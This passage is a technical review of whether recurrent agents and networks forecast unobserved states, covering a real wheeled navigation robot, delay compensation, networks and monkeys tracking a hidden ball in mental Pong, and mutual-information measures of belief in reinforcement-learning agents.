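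In Simmons-Edler and colleagues' arena, cows wander and run out as the agent eats them, and predators chase the agent when they see it. An agent that returns to a patch of food after the cows have had time to come back might be predicting a change, or it might have learned to stay away for a while after eating. The study's decoders estimate the agent's own past and future positions. To detect whether the agent predicts change, they would have to estimate where a predator will be after it leaves the agent's view.

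## A physical robot that predicts its motion and corrects itself

The blind agents in Wijmans and colleagues' simulated houses moved exactly 25 centimetres with each unobstructed step and always had their correct position. A physical robot takes time to speed up and slow down, and its estimate of its own position drifts, so a network steering one would benefit from predicting its motion. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that a network had learned to do this. They ran 262 episodes with a real wheeled robot, steered by a recurrent network trained in simulation by reinforcement learning.

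In *Out of the box robot navigation and spatial AI*, NAVER LABS Europe confidently states that the agent predicts its next position from its last command, then uses its sensors to correct the prediction. These are the two steps of the Kalman filter, though nobody built them into the network.

### Driving on old information

In *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments*, Bono, Poirier and colleagues (2024) give their network a colour image, a scan of the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction, its previous command, and a running estimate of the robot's position based on how far the wheels have turned (odometry). The network also receives the goal's position relative to the starting point. This input stays the same as the robot moves, so the network has to work out where the goal is relative to the robot's current position.

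Three times a second, the network chooses one of 28 commands. Each combines one of four forward speeds (0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1 metre per second) with one of seven turning rates, from 3 radians per second in one direction to 3 in the other.

The robot keeps moving while the network computes. A command based on the readings at one decision takes effect at the next, a third of a second later, and lasts for another third of a second. At top speed, the robot travels 33 centimetres before the command takes effect and 67 centimetres by the time it ends. If the scan shows an opening 50 centimetres ahead, a robot that treats the scan as current will start its turn when the opening is 17 centimetres away. NAVER LABS Europe's *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation* gives the usual speed as 0.7 metres per second. At that speed, the robot travels 23 centimetres before the command takes effect. An agent that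 stops before each observation avoids this problem, but it is slow.

The network has the information it needs to allow for the delay, because the robot carries out the previous command in the meantime. It could use this information in either of the two ways that *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) describes for delayed agents in general. The agent can estimate the current state from the last observation and the actions since then, and choose an action for that state. Or it can learn a direct mapping from the last observation and recent actions to the next action. Both methods use the same information and can produce the same driving with enough training, but only the first involves estimating where the robot is.

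Engineers face the same delay with vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *VLASH* (2025) describes the explicit remedy, which adds the known actions to the old state, s₃ = s₁ + a₁ + a₂, and has the network act on the result. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared this with three other remedies. On a set of simulated physics tasks, the best one used a small added network to adjust the outdated action based on the newest observation, without rolling the state forward. With a delay of eight steps, a robot using this method still solved over 90% of tasks, compared with under 40% for one that ignored the delay. So anticipation helps an agent cope with delay, but an agent that copes with delay is not necessarily forecasting.

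On the real robot, Janny and colleagues found that delays between 130 and 325 milliseconds made little difference. If the network always predicted a third of a second ahead, its forecast would have been about 14 centimetres too far forward at the shortest delay and the usual speed. That is a small error for a robot that gets a new scan three times a second, so the result is weak evidence either way.

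### What training with realistic motion changed

Most simulators for this kind of navigation move the agent instantly to its next position, or change its speed instantly. Bono and colleagues added a model of how their robot really responds to a command. They fitted it to recordings of the robot and ran it ten times between decisions. For forward speed, it is

v̈ = f²(v* − v) − 2ζf v̇

where v is the robot's speed, v* is the commanded speed, f sets how quickly the robot responds, and ζ is the damping, which resists changes in speed. A second equation of the same form governs turning.

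In Janny and colleagues' experiments, the real robot reached its goal in 92.5% of episodes when its training had included realistic motion, and in 10% when it had not.

Bono and colleagues' simulations help to explain such a large gap. Their agent that trained with instant changes of speed succeeded in 98.0% of episodes under those conditions. When they put the same agent in the same kind of houses with realistic motion, it succeeded in 0.8%. It had evidently learned to navigate, and what failed was the fit between its commands and the robot's response. An agent trained with realistic motion reached 97.4%. (On the real robot, in only 20 episodes each, the gap was smaller, at 40% against 20%.)

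Bono and colleagues take the high score as a sign that the model can learn to anticipate motion and predict its future state. However, the model could outscore an agent trained with instant stops without forecasting anything. A driver who moves from a car to a heavy lorry can learn to brake earlier out of habit, without working out where the lorry will be in two seconds. An agent trained with instant stops would have the wrong habits for a robot with inertia, which would be enough to make it fail.

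An example from NAVER LABS Europe has the same ambiguity. The lab's robot has a safety program that slows or stops it near obstacles. When trained without this program, the robot hesitated at doors and sometimes turned back, because the program kept overriding its commands. After the researchers added the program to the training simulation, the robot passed through doors much more smoothly. The lab says the agent had learned to anticipate its future state, including the program's effect. It may equally have learned to approach doors in a way that seldom triggers the program.

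Training also encouraged the agent to combine several sources of information about its position. In Bono and colleagues' simulator, odometry overstated each step by 1 centimetre on average and added a random heading error of about 1.8 degrees per step. After 60 steps, or 20 seconds, the estimated heading would typically be off by 14 degrees. The agent therefore also received an independent estimate of its position, which did not drift but was noisy and arrived only every 8 to 12 steps. Versions trained without that estimate reached the goal in 25% of real episodes instead of 40%, but each figure comes from 20 episodes, so the difference is only three episodes.

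Bono and colleagues trained their main version with reinforcement learning, but they also trained the network's memory to output the goal's current position relative to the robot, using the true position from the simulator. This extra training directly taught the network to track position, though not to predict it, so the lab's summary is not quite right in attributing the learned motion model to reinforcement learning alone. A version without the extra training did at least as well on the real robot, with 50% success against 40%, so reward was apparently enough to teach some tracking.

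### Changing the robot's physics after training

In their most direct test of the prediction-correction idea, Janny and colleagues left the trained agent unchanged and varied the simulated robot's damping, response time, maximum speed and odometry noise. They then measured how much worse the agent performed.

Doubling the damping and cutting the top speed by 20% have no common unit, so we can't tell from those figures which is the larger disturbance. Janny and colleagues compared such changes by how far each one would take the robot off course without correction. They ran 1,000 five-second command sequences on both the original robot and the altered one, and measured how far the resulting paths diverged.

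A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the robot starts from rest and holds one command. Integrating the equation for v̈ until the speed has settled gives the distance it loses by not reaching full speed at once:

∫(v* − v) dt = 2ζv* / f

With illustrative values of ζ = 1, f = 5 per second and v* = 1 metre per second, the robot loses 0.4 metres and covers 4.6 metres in five seconds. If the damping doubles, it loses 0.8 metres and ends up 0.4 metres behind the original robot. Halving f, which slows the response, has the same effect. If the top speed falls by 20%, to 0.8 metres per second, the robot covers 3.68 metres and ends up 0.92 metres behind, more than twice as far behind as when the damping doubles.

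Janny and colleagues' formula for this distance covers only changes in the robot's motion. Odometry noise changes where the robot seems to be, not where a given series of commands takes it. The test can therefore show that the agent is sensitive to both kinds of change, but it gives weaker support for a claim that the agent is more sensitive to one than to the other.

The agent was sensitive to both. Janny and colleagues describe its sensitivity to the changed motion in two different ways, as a "large effect" in their text and as "good robustness" in the caption to the same results.

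A system that predicts and corrects should be sensitive to both bad odometry and changes in damping. If it relied only on its predictions, bad odometry would not affect its sense of position, and if it relied only on odometry, a change in damping would not affect it either, because odometry would still measure how far the robot had gone. An agent that mixes the two, like a Kalman filter with a gain between 0 and 1, is affected by errors in either.

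But an agent that makes no predictions could show the same pattern. The goal's position is relative to the start, so any agent needs odometry to find it. If odometry overstates distance by 10%, a robot on a straight 10-metre route will stop almost a metre short, and in Bono and colleagues' tests it had to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal. A fixed braking rule could also explain the sensitivity to the motion model. By the formula above, a robot travelling at 1 metre per second needs 0.4 metres to stop, so an agent that always brakes 0.5 metres from a wall is safe. With twice the damping, the robot needs 0.8 metres and hits the wall, even if the agent's position estimate is exact.

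Both explanations predict worse driving when the motion changes, but they differ in what they predict for the agent's estimate of its position. If the experimenter secretly slows the robot, an agent that mixes prediction with odometry should slightly overestimate how far it has travelled, while an agent that relies on odometry alone should estimate its position correctly but still drive badly. Bono and colleagues' version makes this easy to check because its memory outputs the goal's current relative position at every step.

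### Twenty steps without observations

Janny and colleagues also looked for forecasts inside the network. They tried to predict the robot's position at each of the next 20 steps (a little over six seconds) from the agent's hidden state at one moment, without later observations. They compared three methods.

| Method | Mean position error |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the hidden state | 0.767 |
| Probe that also receives the goal and the previous action | 0.441 |
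| The agent's own recurrent update, rolled forward | 0.564 |

The probe in the second row uses information that isn't available at the time of the forecast. Its "previous action" is the action just before the moment being predicted, so to estimate the robot's position 20 steps ahead, the probe is given the command from step 19. That command is a strong hint about where the robot will be, because it indicates whether the robot will be turning, stopping or driving ahead at that point. So the second row's better score, 0.441 compared with 0.767, does not measure what the agent's memory contains.

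In the third method, the researchers applied the agent's own network update repeatedly with no new observations, and read the future positions from the resulting hidden states. If those states stay close to the ones the agent would actually have had, its recurrent update can serve as a predictive model. The error was 26% lower than the linear probe's, so running the network forward recovered information that a linear probe of the present state did not.

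But the update still needs some input in place of the missing observations, and a trained three-layer network supplied it. This network could have learned part of the forecast. It resembles the component M in Freeman and colleagues' agents, except that M was trained on reward as part of the agent, while this network was added afterwards. A linear probe is also a weak baseline for a method with three trained layers. Rolling forward an untrained recurrent network with the same kind of helper network would show how much of the improvement comes from what the agent learned.

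Even a perfect result would not settle what the agent knows, because the agent itself chooses the commands that the robot will receive, a weakness shared by Wijmans and colleagues' probes of future positions. At 0.7 metres per second, the robot covers about 4.7 metres in 20 steps. Inertia would account for about 0.3 metres of that, using the illustrative values from earlier. If the robot turned right immediately instead of going straight, it would end up 6.6 metres away from where it would otherwise have been. Nearly all of the uncertainty at this range is therefore about the agent's own decisions, and a probe can do well by decoding the agent's planned actions.

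The agent's knowledge of the dynamics would be easier to detect in predictions one or two steps ahead, when the next command is already fixed and inertia matters most. In a cleaner test at any range, the experimenter would choose a random series of commands, so the agent's plan could not help predict the motion. The experimenter would then roll the hidden state forward with those commands as input and compare the result with where the robot goes when it carries them out.

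The error at 20 steps may also be a poor predictor of how well the robot drives. Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that follows a curved path. They compared six ways of estimating the robot's position. Two of these resemble the explanations considered here: pure odometry, and an extended Kalman filter, which predicts with odometry and corrects with sightings of landmarks. They ranked the six by their error after 20 steps without landmarks, and again by their error on a recorded drive with landmarks available as usual. Then they used each one to steer the robot.

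The ranking under normal correction closely matched the driving results, with a rank correlation of 0.923, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The ranking from the 20 steps without landmarks had a correlation of 0.774 and put the wrong estimator first in 18 of 24 conditions, compared with 5 of 24 for the other ranking. The correlation rose to 0.916 when the 20-step test included landmark readings at every step, so the long horizon alone was not the problem. Janny and colleagues' robot gets a new scan every third of a second, so a forecast that goes wrong after six seconds might never affect its driving, and good driving does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

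### Which inputs and memories the agent uses

An analysis of each input's importance showed that the agent relied on the distance scan and ignored the colour camera. NAVER LABS Europe thinks this is one reason the agent transfers so well to the real world, since simulated scans, unlike simulated images, look almost exactly like real ones. When the researchers added training signals to force the agent to use the camera, it still navigated very well in simulation, but success on the real robot dropped to zero. The robot got stuck repeating the same behaviour indefinitely.

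The robot would probably keep driving normally if someone covered its camera, which is the obvious way to test it with missing input. An observer who didn't know about the scan might then credit the robot with an impressive internal model.

To test what the memory contributes, Janny and colleagues set the hidden state to zero at regular intervals. Resetting it every three seconds, or nine decisions, reduced the success rate from 100% to 75%. So the agent uses information that is more than a moment old, but it can do much of its driving without it.

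The 100% figure comes from runs in which the researchers wiped the robot's memory when it came within 2 metres of the goal. When they left the memory alone, only 40% of episodes succeeded, so something in it evidently interfered near the end of the journey. Bono and colleagues also had trouble with their robot's memory. The robot gave up too quickly on doorways where it had briefly got stuck. They suspected that its memory had marked the passage as blocked, because the agent rarely got stuck like this in simulation and had learned to give up on such places quickly. They wiped the memory every ten seconds in all their real-world runs, and the robot gave up less often.

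The number of episodes is uncertain too. Janny and colleagues label the memory experiment as having 14 episodes per condition, but its success rates of 75%, 80% and 85% are impossible with 14 episodes and fit 20. With 20, the drop from 100% to 75% is five extra failures. If wiping had no effect, a gap that large would occur about 5% of the time.

Wiping the memory is also a poor test of whether the agent predicts its own motion. To predict one step ahead, the agent needs its current speed, which it can estimate well from two successive position readings or its previous command. It would have these again almost immediately after a wipe. Its record of where it has been, which routes it has tried and what it saw there would take longer to rebuild. The drop in performance after a wipe is therefore better evidence for that kind of memory, which may include something like the maps in blind agents.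 Researchers could learn more by editing the memory selectively. *Contact-Consistent Learning of Persistent Route Memory for Blind Legged Navigation* (2026) describes a four-legged robot without vision whose memory the researchers test by intervening on it, instead of only decoding it.

### How far ahead it plans

Janny and colleagues conclude that the agent's memory contains fairly precise plans over a limited horizon. They found no evidence that it holds a correct plan for a long route.

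For longer periods, NAVER LABS Europe offers the agent's value estimate, which is the future reward that reinforcement learning trains the network to predict. In one episode it describes, people blocked a doorway on the robot's route. The robot tried another way round and the estimate fell, eventually below zero. When the robot gave up and turned back, the estimate immediately rose sharply. The robot finally got through a different door, and at the goal the estimate settled at 2.5, the reward for success.

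In Bono and colleagues' version of the task, the agent also earns reward for each metre it cuts from the walking distance to the goal, and loses 0.01 per step and 0.1 per collision. If future rewards count in full, an agent 10 metres away and sure to arrive in 50 steps should predict a total reward of 10 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 12. A value below zero means the agent predicts that it will do badly from where it is. The jump in value when the agent turned back therefore suggests that it predicted the new direction would succeed.

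The agent need not have planned a route, though. In training, being stuck in a dead end would usually have preceded a period of low reward, and driving freely after turning round a period of high reward. A network could learn that association and produce the same rise and fall. The agent also chose the blocked door first and then spent time on a route that led nowhere, so any plan it had was wrong for much of the episode. This is also a single run, which the researchers interpreted afterwards.

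### A robot that never drove blind

The main limit of the study is that Janny and colleagues corrupted the agent's odometry but never cut off its observations while it drove. The 20-step forecasts ran without observations, but they were not used for steering. The experiments therefore show how the agent copes with misleading information about its position, but not whether it could use a prediction to get through a gap in observations.

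Cutting off all of a physical robot's sensors is difficult. *REAL* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that crosses obstacles after losing its vision one metre in front of them. The researchers removed only vision, because the motors halt immediately without the body's own sensors, so the robot could still use those sensors to guide its movement. A wheeled robot is easier to test without any sensors, since it doesn't fall over.

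Prediction can also cause a recognisable mistake when the sensors are off. In *CAP* (2026), a humanoid robot with an explicit world model climbs four stairs with its camera fully covered and then steps onto a flat floor. The model has no image to correct it, so it can keep indicating stairs. The robot took one more high step on the flat floor before it adjusted, and a version trained without random gaps in the model's output kept its stair-step timing for two steps. A prediction would produce this kind of carry-over from the stairs, but so would a memory that simply holds on to "stairs".

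A blackout for Janny and colleagues' robot would have to remove the scan, the odometry and any independent position estimate together. A scan full of zeros would be a poor replacement because it would look like obstacles touching the robot on all sides. The robot would need a signal that its sensing had failed, like the one Fan and Obst's air hockey defender received when tracking failed, and some training in which its readings drop out. Even that might not be enough. Raghavan and Singh trained some of their estimators on longer gaps between landmark sightings. One of them then strayed 1.06 metres from its path instead of 1.72 when several sensing problems occurred together, but the benefit didn't carry over reliably to other estimators or to blackouts on their own.

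With a blackout in place, the experimenter could repeat the two tests from the corridor example. If the goal is straight ahead and the robot has to stand still for one second of a three-second blackout, with the stop recorded, an agent that predicts from its commands would drive for about a second longer. If the experimenter also secretly lowered the top speed from 1 to 0.8 metres per second, the same agent should stop short of the goal by roughly a fifth of the distance it drove blind.

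## Networks and monkeys that track a hidden ball

Mental Pong is a version of the video game Pong in which the ball disappears before it reaches the paddle. In *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022) gave the task to twelve people, two monkeys and several hundred recurrent networks. They wanted to know whether people and monkeys follow the hidden ball in their minds. They trained some networks only to place the paddle and others to output the ball's position as well, so the study also shows what a network learns when it isn't explicitly trained to track the ball.

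### The task

The ball starts at a random position, moves right at a constant speed, and bounces off the top or bottom wall at most once. A large rectangle, the occluder, covers the last part of its route. The ball is visible for 15 to 45 network time steps and then hidden for another 15 to 45. A step is about 42 milliseconds, so each phase lasts 0.6 to 1.9 seconds. The player slides the paddle up or down the right-hand edge and can start as soon as the ball moves.

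The monkeys first learned the game with the ball in full view. They did well in the first session after the researchers added the occluder. The researchers trained them on 50 combinations of starting position and velocity, then tested them on 150 new ones. The monkeys did just as well on the first trial of each new combination, so they had not simply memorised a response to each trained combination.

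### Two ways to meet the ball

Suppose the frame runs from −10 to 10 in height. The ball disappears at height 2, rising by 0.4 per step, with 30 steps to go. Without a wall, it would arrive at height 2 + 30 × 0.4 = 14. The wall at height 10 reflects it, so it arrives at 20 − 14 = 6.

A player could work out where the ball will arrive while it is still visible, and remember the answer until then. Or the player could update an estimate of the ball's position at every step, from 2.4 to 2.8 and so on up to the wall at step 20, then back down to 6 at step 30. Both methods put the paddle in the same place.

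Both strategies correctly forecast where the ball will end up, but the early calculation produces only that forecast. A network could learn it as a direct mapping from what it saw to where the paddle should go, much like a habit. At step 15, a network that tracks the ball has an estimate of its current height, 8, while a network that calculated the endpoint early has only the endpoint, 6.

A player who tracks the hidden ball doesn't have to work out when it will arrive, because the player's estimate of its position will be at the right height when it does. But the paddle takes about a second to move from the middle of the frame to the top, and the ball is hidden for only 0.9 seconds on average, so a player who predicts the endpoint early has more time to move the paddle there.

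### Four kinds of training

The networks had only 10 or 20 units and received compressed video frames. During training, the researchers graded the paddle output only at the start of the trial and when the ball arrived, so the output in between did not affect the grade.

One group of networks trained on the paddle alone. A second group also had to output the ball's position while it was visible. The other two groups had to output the ball's position throughout the trial, even while it was hidden. One used the same outputs for the visible and hidden phases, and the other used separate outputs for each.

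All four kinds learned the task. Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri (2025), in *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, give the average distance between paddle and ball on arrival, in degrees of visual angle:

| What the network trained to output | Average error |
|---|---|
| Paddle only | 1.72 |
| Paddle, and ball while visible | 1.88 |
| Paddle, and ball throughout (same outputs) | 2.25 |
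| Paddle, and ball throughout (separate outputs) | 2.02 |
| *Monkeys, for comparison* | *0.84 and 1.02* |

The networks trained on the paddle alone were the most accurate, so a network could do well at this task without any training to track the ball. This result doesn't show that tracking is a bad strategy, because the training gave every output equal weight, so the paddle counted for less in networks that had other outputs to get right.

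### Comparing the errors

To see which networks behaved most like primates, Rajalingham and colleagues compared their mistakes on the same 200 combinations of starting position and velocity. For each combination they calculated the player's average error, including its direction, and removed the part that depended only on where the ball really ended up. They then measured how closely a network's pattern of errors matched the human one:

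consistency = r(m, h) / √(r(m, m) × r(h, h))

Here r(m, h) is the correlation between the network's errors and the human errors. The terms in the denominator correct for noise, and each is the correlation between two random halves of the same player's trials. A score of 1 means the error patterns are identical apart from noise.

The monkeys scored 0.89. Two other people, whom the researchers kept out of the main human data, scored 0.95, about as high as any player could be expected to score.

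Most networks scored lower than the monkeys. Accuracy explained about 1% of the variation in how closely the networks' errors resembled humans' errors, and almost none of the variation in how closely they resembled monkeys'. How well a linear probe could read the hidden ball's position from a network's activity explained more of the variation, 36% for resemblance to humans and 39% for resemblance to monkeys. The network whose errors were most like humans' had 20 units and was trained to output the ball's position throughout, with separate outputs for the two phases.

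Rajalingham and colleagues also tested whether smooth activity produces primate-like errors, since training a network to follow a smoothly moving ball might make its activity smoother. They trained more networks on the paddle alone, but with a penalty for fast or jerky activity. These networks resembled people more than the ordinary paddle-only networks, but less than the networks trained to track the ball with separate outputs.

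The comparison is still only indirect evidence about how primates do the task. People and monkeys made larger errors when the ball moved further up or down while hidden, as if they expected it to stay near the height where they last saw it. The researchers reproduced this pattern with a simulation that underestimates the ball's vertical speed at every step. Calculating the endpoint once with the same underestimate would produce the same average error. If the estimated speed is 10% too low and the ball moves 12 degrees vertically without bouncing, both methods end up 1.2 degrees short.

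The networks' internal activity also suggests that they keep updating the ball's position while it is hidden. This requires retaining the ball's velocity, which a network that had already computed the endpoint would no longer need. Linear probes could decode velocity throughout the hidden phase, and the velocity signal became clearer after the ball disappeared. No network was trained to output velocity, but the probes decoded it better in networks trained to output position.

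### What the monkeys' neurons carried

For the 2025 study, the researchers recorded 1,889 neurons in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of two monkeys as they played. This area, near the top of the front of the brain, is involved in timing. The monkeys played 79 of the 200 combinations, and the ball bounced in 26 of those.

The researchers trained a single linear decoder to estimate the ball's position from the neurons' activity, using half of the combinations, and tested it on the other half. The decoder's weights stayed the same throughout the trial. Its estimates correlated with the ball's true horizontal position (0.97) and height (0.83), and were not significantly worse when the ball was hidden.

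The horizontal figure is less impressive than it looks, because the ball always moves to the right, so neural activity that only tracked elapsed time would predict much of the ball's horizontal position. Height is a better test, but even 0.83 could come from a brain that doesn't track the ball. If the ball never bounces, and the height where it disappears is unrelated to the height where it arrives, a brain could store both heights without updating them, and a decoder could output their average. Over the whole hidden phase, that average has a correlation of 0.87 with the ball's true height.

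However, such a decoder would be exactly right halfway through the hidden phase and much worse at both ends, where the correlation would fall to 0.71. The real decoder's accuracy stayed fairly stable over time, which is better evidence of tracking than the 0.83 itself.

The monkeys could move their eyes and hands freely, and their gaze tended to stay near the hidden ball, so the decoder might have been relying on eye movements. When the researchers statistically removed the effects of eye movement, hand movement and elapsed time separately, the correlation with the ball's position stayed above 0.6 in each case.

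A remaining weakness is that they averaged each neuron's activity over many repeats of the same trial. If the monkey's estimate jumped from the last seen height to the endpoint at a different moment on each trial, the average would still change gradually, like the position of a real ball.

### Using the networks to interpret the neurons

Rajalingham and colleagues then compared the recordings with the networks from the 2022 study. For pairs of moments in the hidden phase, they measured how much the neurons' activity differed between the two moments, and they did the same for each network. A network resembles the brain on this measure if moments with similar activity in one also have similar activity in the other.

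The more accurately a probe could read the hidden ball's position from a network, the more the network resembled the brain. The probe's accuracy explained 52% of the variation in how closely networks resembled the brain, compared with 24% for accuracy at the task. The researchers built the networks before they made the recordings, so they could not have adjusted the networks to fit the recordings.

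About 250 milliseconds after the ball began to move, long before it disappeared, a decoder could estimate from the monkeys' neurons where the ball would end up. When this early estimate was wrong, the monkeys tended to miss in the same direction. In every kind of network, including those trained only on the paddle, the endpoint instead became decodable only gradually.

So the paddle-only networks did not simply compute the endpoint early and hold it, at least not in a form that a linear decoder could read. They may not have needed to, because their paddle output could jump to any height at the last moment, whereas the monkeys had to move a slow paddle into place.

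The early signal doesn't prove that the monkeys computed the endpoint early either. A decoder that first estimated the ball's position and velocity and then calculated the endpoint from them did nearly as well as one that decoded the endpoint directly, so some of the prediction may have happened in the decoder.

The same problem affects a later analysis of 1,889 neurons recorded during a ball-interception task. In *Hypothesis-driven identification of neural algorithms with dynamical structure-preserving manifolds*, Calbick, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote the laws of motion, including bounces, into a network's connections without training it. The network matched the neurons better than task-trained networks did and reproduced the early endpoint signal. It also led the researchers to predict, and then confirm, that the ball's entire future path could be decoded from the monkeys' early activity.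 But when the ball doesn't bounce, a linear decoder can work out that path from the ball's present position and velocity alone.

Other recordings count against continuous tracking. In *Mechanisms of Multi-Object Working Memory and Motion Prediction in the Primate Brain*, a doctoral thesis that Jazayeri co-supervised, Watters (2025) recorded from monkeys' frontal cortex during another motion-prediction task. The activity mostly reflected where the monkeys expected the hidden object to be at a later moment, and was not consistent with them simulating the object in real time. Rajalingham and colleagues suggest that the monkeys in mental Pong may have used both methods, quickly estimating the endpoint and then refining that estimate by tracking the ball.

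Editing the estimate while the ball is hidden would be a more decisive test, and it would be easiest in a network. In the earlier example, the ball is at height 8 and still rising at step 15. If the experimenter raises the network's internal estimate to 9, a network that tracks the ball should predict that it hits the wall sooner and arrives at 5 instead of 6. The paddle should then end up one degree lower, even though the edit raised the estimate. A network that holds the endpoint should still move the paddle to 6. If the edit only changed the paddle output directly, the paddle would end up higher.

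### Does the task alone produce tracking?

In mental Pong, networks trained only to control the paddle played well, but a linear probe could not reliably read the hidden ball's position from them. The position was easier to read in networks trained to output it while the ball was hidden. The probe's accuracy varied among the paddle-only networks, so some may have partly tracked the ball, or stored its position in a form that a linear probe would miss.

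In *Monkeys engage in visual simulation to solve complex problems*, Ahuja, Yusif Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) got a different result with another task, a game called Planko, in which a ball sits above up to ten planks and the player says whether it will land in the left or the right catcher. They trained a recurrent network and a feedforward network to predict only which catcher the ball would land in. They then trained decoders on each network's activity, one for each of 16 points along the ball's path, and compared them with decoders trained on the picture of the board. Twelve of the recurrent network's 16 decoders did better than those trained on the picture, compared with only one of the feedforward network's. According to the Carney Institute for Brain Science (2024), the recurrent network also matched the monkeys' play most closely.

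The recurrent network had evidently learned to represent the ball's path without being trained to. Planko probably leaves less room for a shortcut, because a fall through several tilted planks depends on each collision in turn, while a single bounce off a flat wall takes one line of arithmetic. But the board stays in view the whole time, so the network doesn't have to remember anything. The decoders also show only that the network's activity contained the path, not that the network followed the ball along it from moment to moment.

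Models can learn to track a hidden ball without training on that task. In *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation*, Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues (2023) tested models that had learned to predict videos of other things, such as falling dominoes and rolling objects, but had never trained on mental Pong. They showed each model the visible part of a trial and let it run on its own predictions while the ball was hidden. The best models each combined a visual network, trained on video mostly filmed from a person's point of view, with a small recurrent network that predicted the visual network's next output. These models' activity predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons with a score of 46% to 49%, compared with 61% for the ball's true position and velocity. Without the recurrent network, the same visual networks scored 19% and 25%.

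These models also encoded the hidden ball's position and velocity nearly as well as the monkeys' neurons did. But most of the predictive models that Nayebi and colleagues trained did much worse, and one pixel-by-pixel video model predicted that the ball would stand still. Models trained for general prediction can therefore track a hidden ball in an unfamiliar game, but their success depends heavily on what they learned to predict and how they represent visual input.

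All of these networks had an easier problem than an agent in an open environment. The mental Pong networks learned from the correct paddle position, not from trial and error with a reward. They followed one ball, which moved at constant speed, and the occluder was always in the same part of the frame. Their input never included the paddle, and their outputs didn't affect the ball, so they could learn to track the ball without learning the effects of their own actions. An agent that pushes a ball behind a wall would have to predict how its push moved the ball, and it may also have to decide whether the ball is worth tracking.

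## What recurrent agents remember about things they cannot observe

The networks that played mental Pong learned from the correct paddle position. Lambrechts and colleagues ran an early direct test of what networks learn about unobserved parts of the environment when they learn from reward instead. They compared each network's hidden state with the belief state, which is the probability of each possible state of the environment given the past.

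Their networks learned to estimate Q-values, the future reward that follows each action. The networks never received a belief or the rules for updating one. The researchers knew the rules and calculated the beliefs separately.

### Measuring a belief in bits

To compare the two, Lambrechts and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

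I(h; b) = Σ p(h, b) log₂ [p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b))]

Here p(h, b) is the probability that hidden state h and belief b occur together, and p(h) p(b) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. (For continuous quantities, the sum becomes an integral.) If they are unrelated, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is 0 bits. If the hidden state always reveals which of eight equally likely beliefs is correct, the mutual information is 3 bits, because picking one of eight takes three yes-or-no questions. The measure counts information in any form, including those a linear probe would miss.

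A hidden state is a long list of numbers that rarely repeats exactly, so the researchers could not simply count how often each pair occurs. Instead, they trained a separate network to distinguish real pairs, in which the hidden state and the belief come from the same moment, from shuffled ones. This network gives each pair a score T, and

I(h; b) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − ln(average of eᵀ over shuffled pairs)

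Training maximizes the right-hand side by raising the scores of real pairs and lowering those of shuffled pairs. The result is a lower bound on the mutual information, and dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits.

### A maze and a mountain

The first environment was a T-shaped maze with a corridor 50 or 100 cells long and a treasure to one side of the crossroads at the end. The agent's first observation showed which side the treasure was on. After that, the agent had to track its position in the corridor from its own moves. In a harder version of the 50-cell maze, it moved in a random direction 30% of the time.

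The agent has to remember only one bit to choose the right turn. Estimating Q-values takes more information, because future reward counts for 2% less with each step of delay. The treasure is worth 4 at the crossroads but 4 × 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 1.46 at the start of the shorter corridor, so a network that estimates Q-values well has to represent how far along the corridor the agent is.

In the other environment, a mountain, the agent observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude and has to infer its position. In one version, it also doesn't know which way it is facing. Position is continuous here, so the researchers could not calculate the belief exactly and approximated it with a particle filter, which keeps a large set of guesses about the agent's position. The filter moves each guess according to the agent's action, with some random variation, and then favours the guesses that best fit the new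 altitude reading. The scoring network took the whole resulting set as input.

The 50-cell maze without random moves has 102 equally likely combinations of position and treasure side, so a perfect memory would have log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits of information about the belief. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. Across the five test environments, the linear correlation between mutual information and reward ranged from 0.53 to 0.82.

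Part of this correlation arises because a better agent visits more of the maze. An agent that never leaves the first ten cells has only 20 states to distinguish, so its mutual information can't exceed log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, however good its memory is. But Lambrechts and colleagues also measured the mutual information on histories produced by fully random actions, which don't depend on how well the agent has learned to act. The mutual information still rose during training, so the memory itself must have improved.

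They then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, along with noisy observations of them. During training, the hidden state gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones. This continued long after the agent had learned to act optimally. An agent trained on reward may therefore have good forecasts for things that affected its reward but none for things that never did.

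A hidden state can have high mutual information with the belief even if the network never calculated the belief. The belief is a function of the history, so a hidden state that stored every past observation and action would get the highest possible score. In the maze without random moves, storing the first observation and a count of steps along the corridor is enough to get that score. In the maze with random moves, the correct belief spreads over several cells, and the measure can't distinguish a network that works out this spread from one that only stores the counts needed to work it out.

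A learned memory update may also be less general than a true belief update. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones to avoid other aircraft when traffic data were late or missing. When a supervisor temporarily took over the steering, a drone's memory kept updating, but afterwards less information about the task could be read from it, and collisions became more likely.

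A true belief update works whoever chooses the manoeuvres, as long as it has a record of them. The drone's observations included its recent turns. The learned update may have worked well mainly on histories like those the drone produced itself, although the supervisor's manoeuvres could also have led to situations that were harder to track. A network that received information about the interruption had 74% fewer collisions afterwards. A long blackout is also an unfamiliar history, so a memory that tracks the belief well under normal conditions might fail during one.

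### Foraging among cows and predators

Simmons-Edler and colleagues studied foraging agents in ForageWorld, an environment containing cows and predators that an agent often cannot see. The agent has no explicit world model, only a recurrent network with a hidden state of 512 numbers. It earns the most reward when its health, food, drink and energy are all above half their maximum.

The agent clearly used its memory. Versions without a recurrent network got trapped in small loops and died much sooner.

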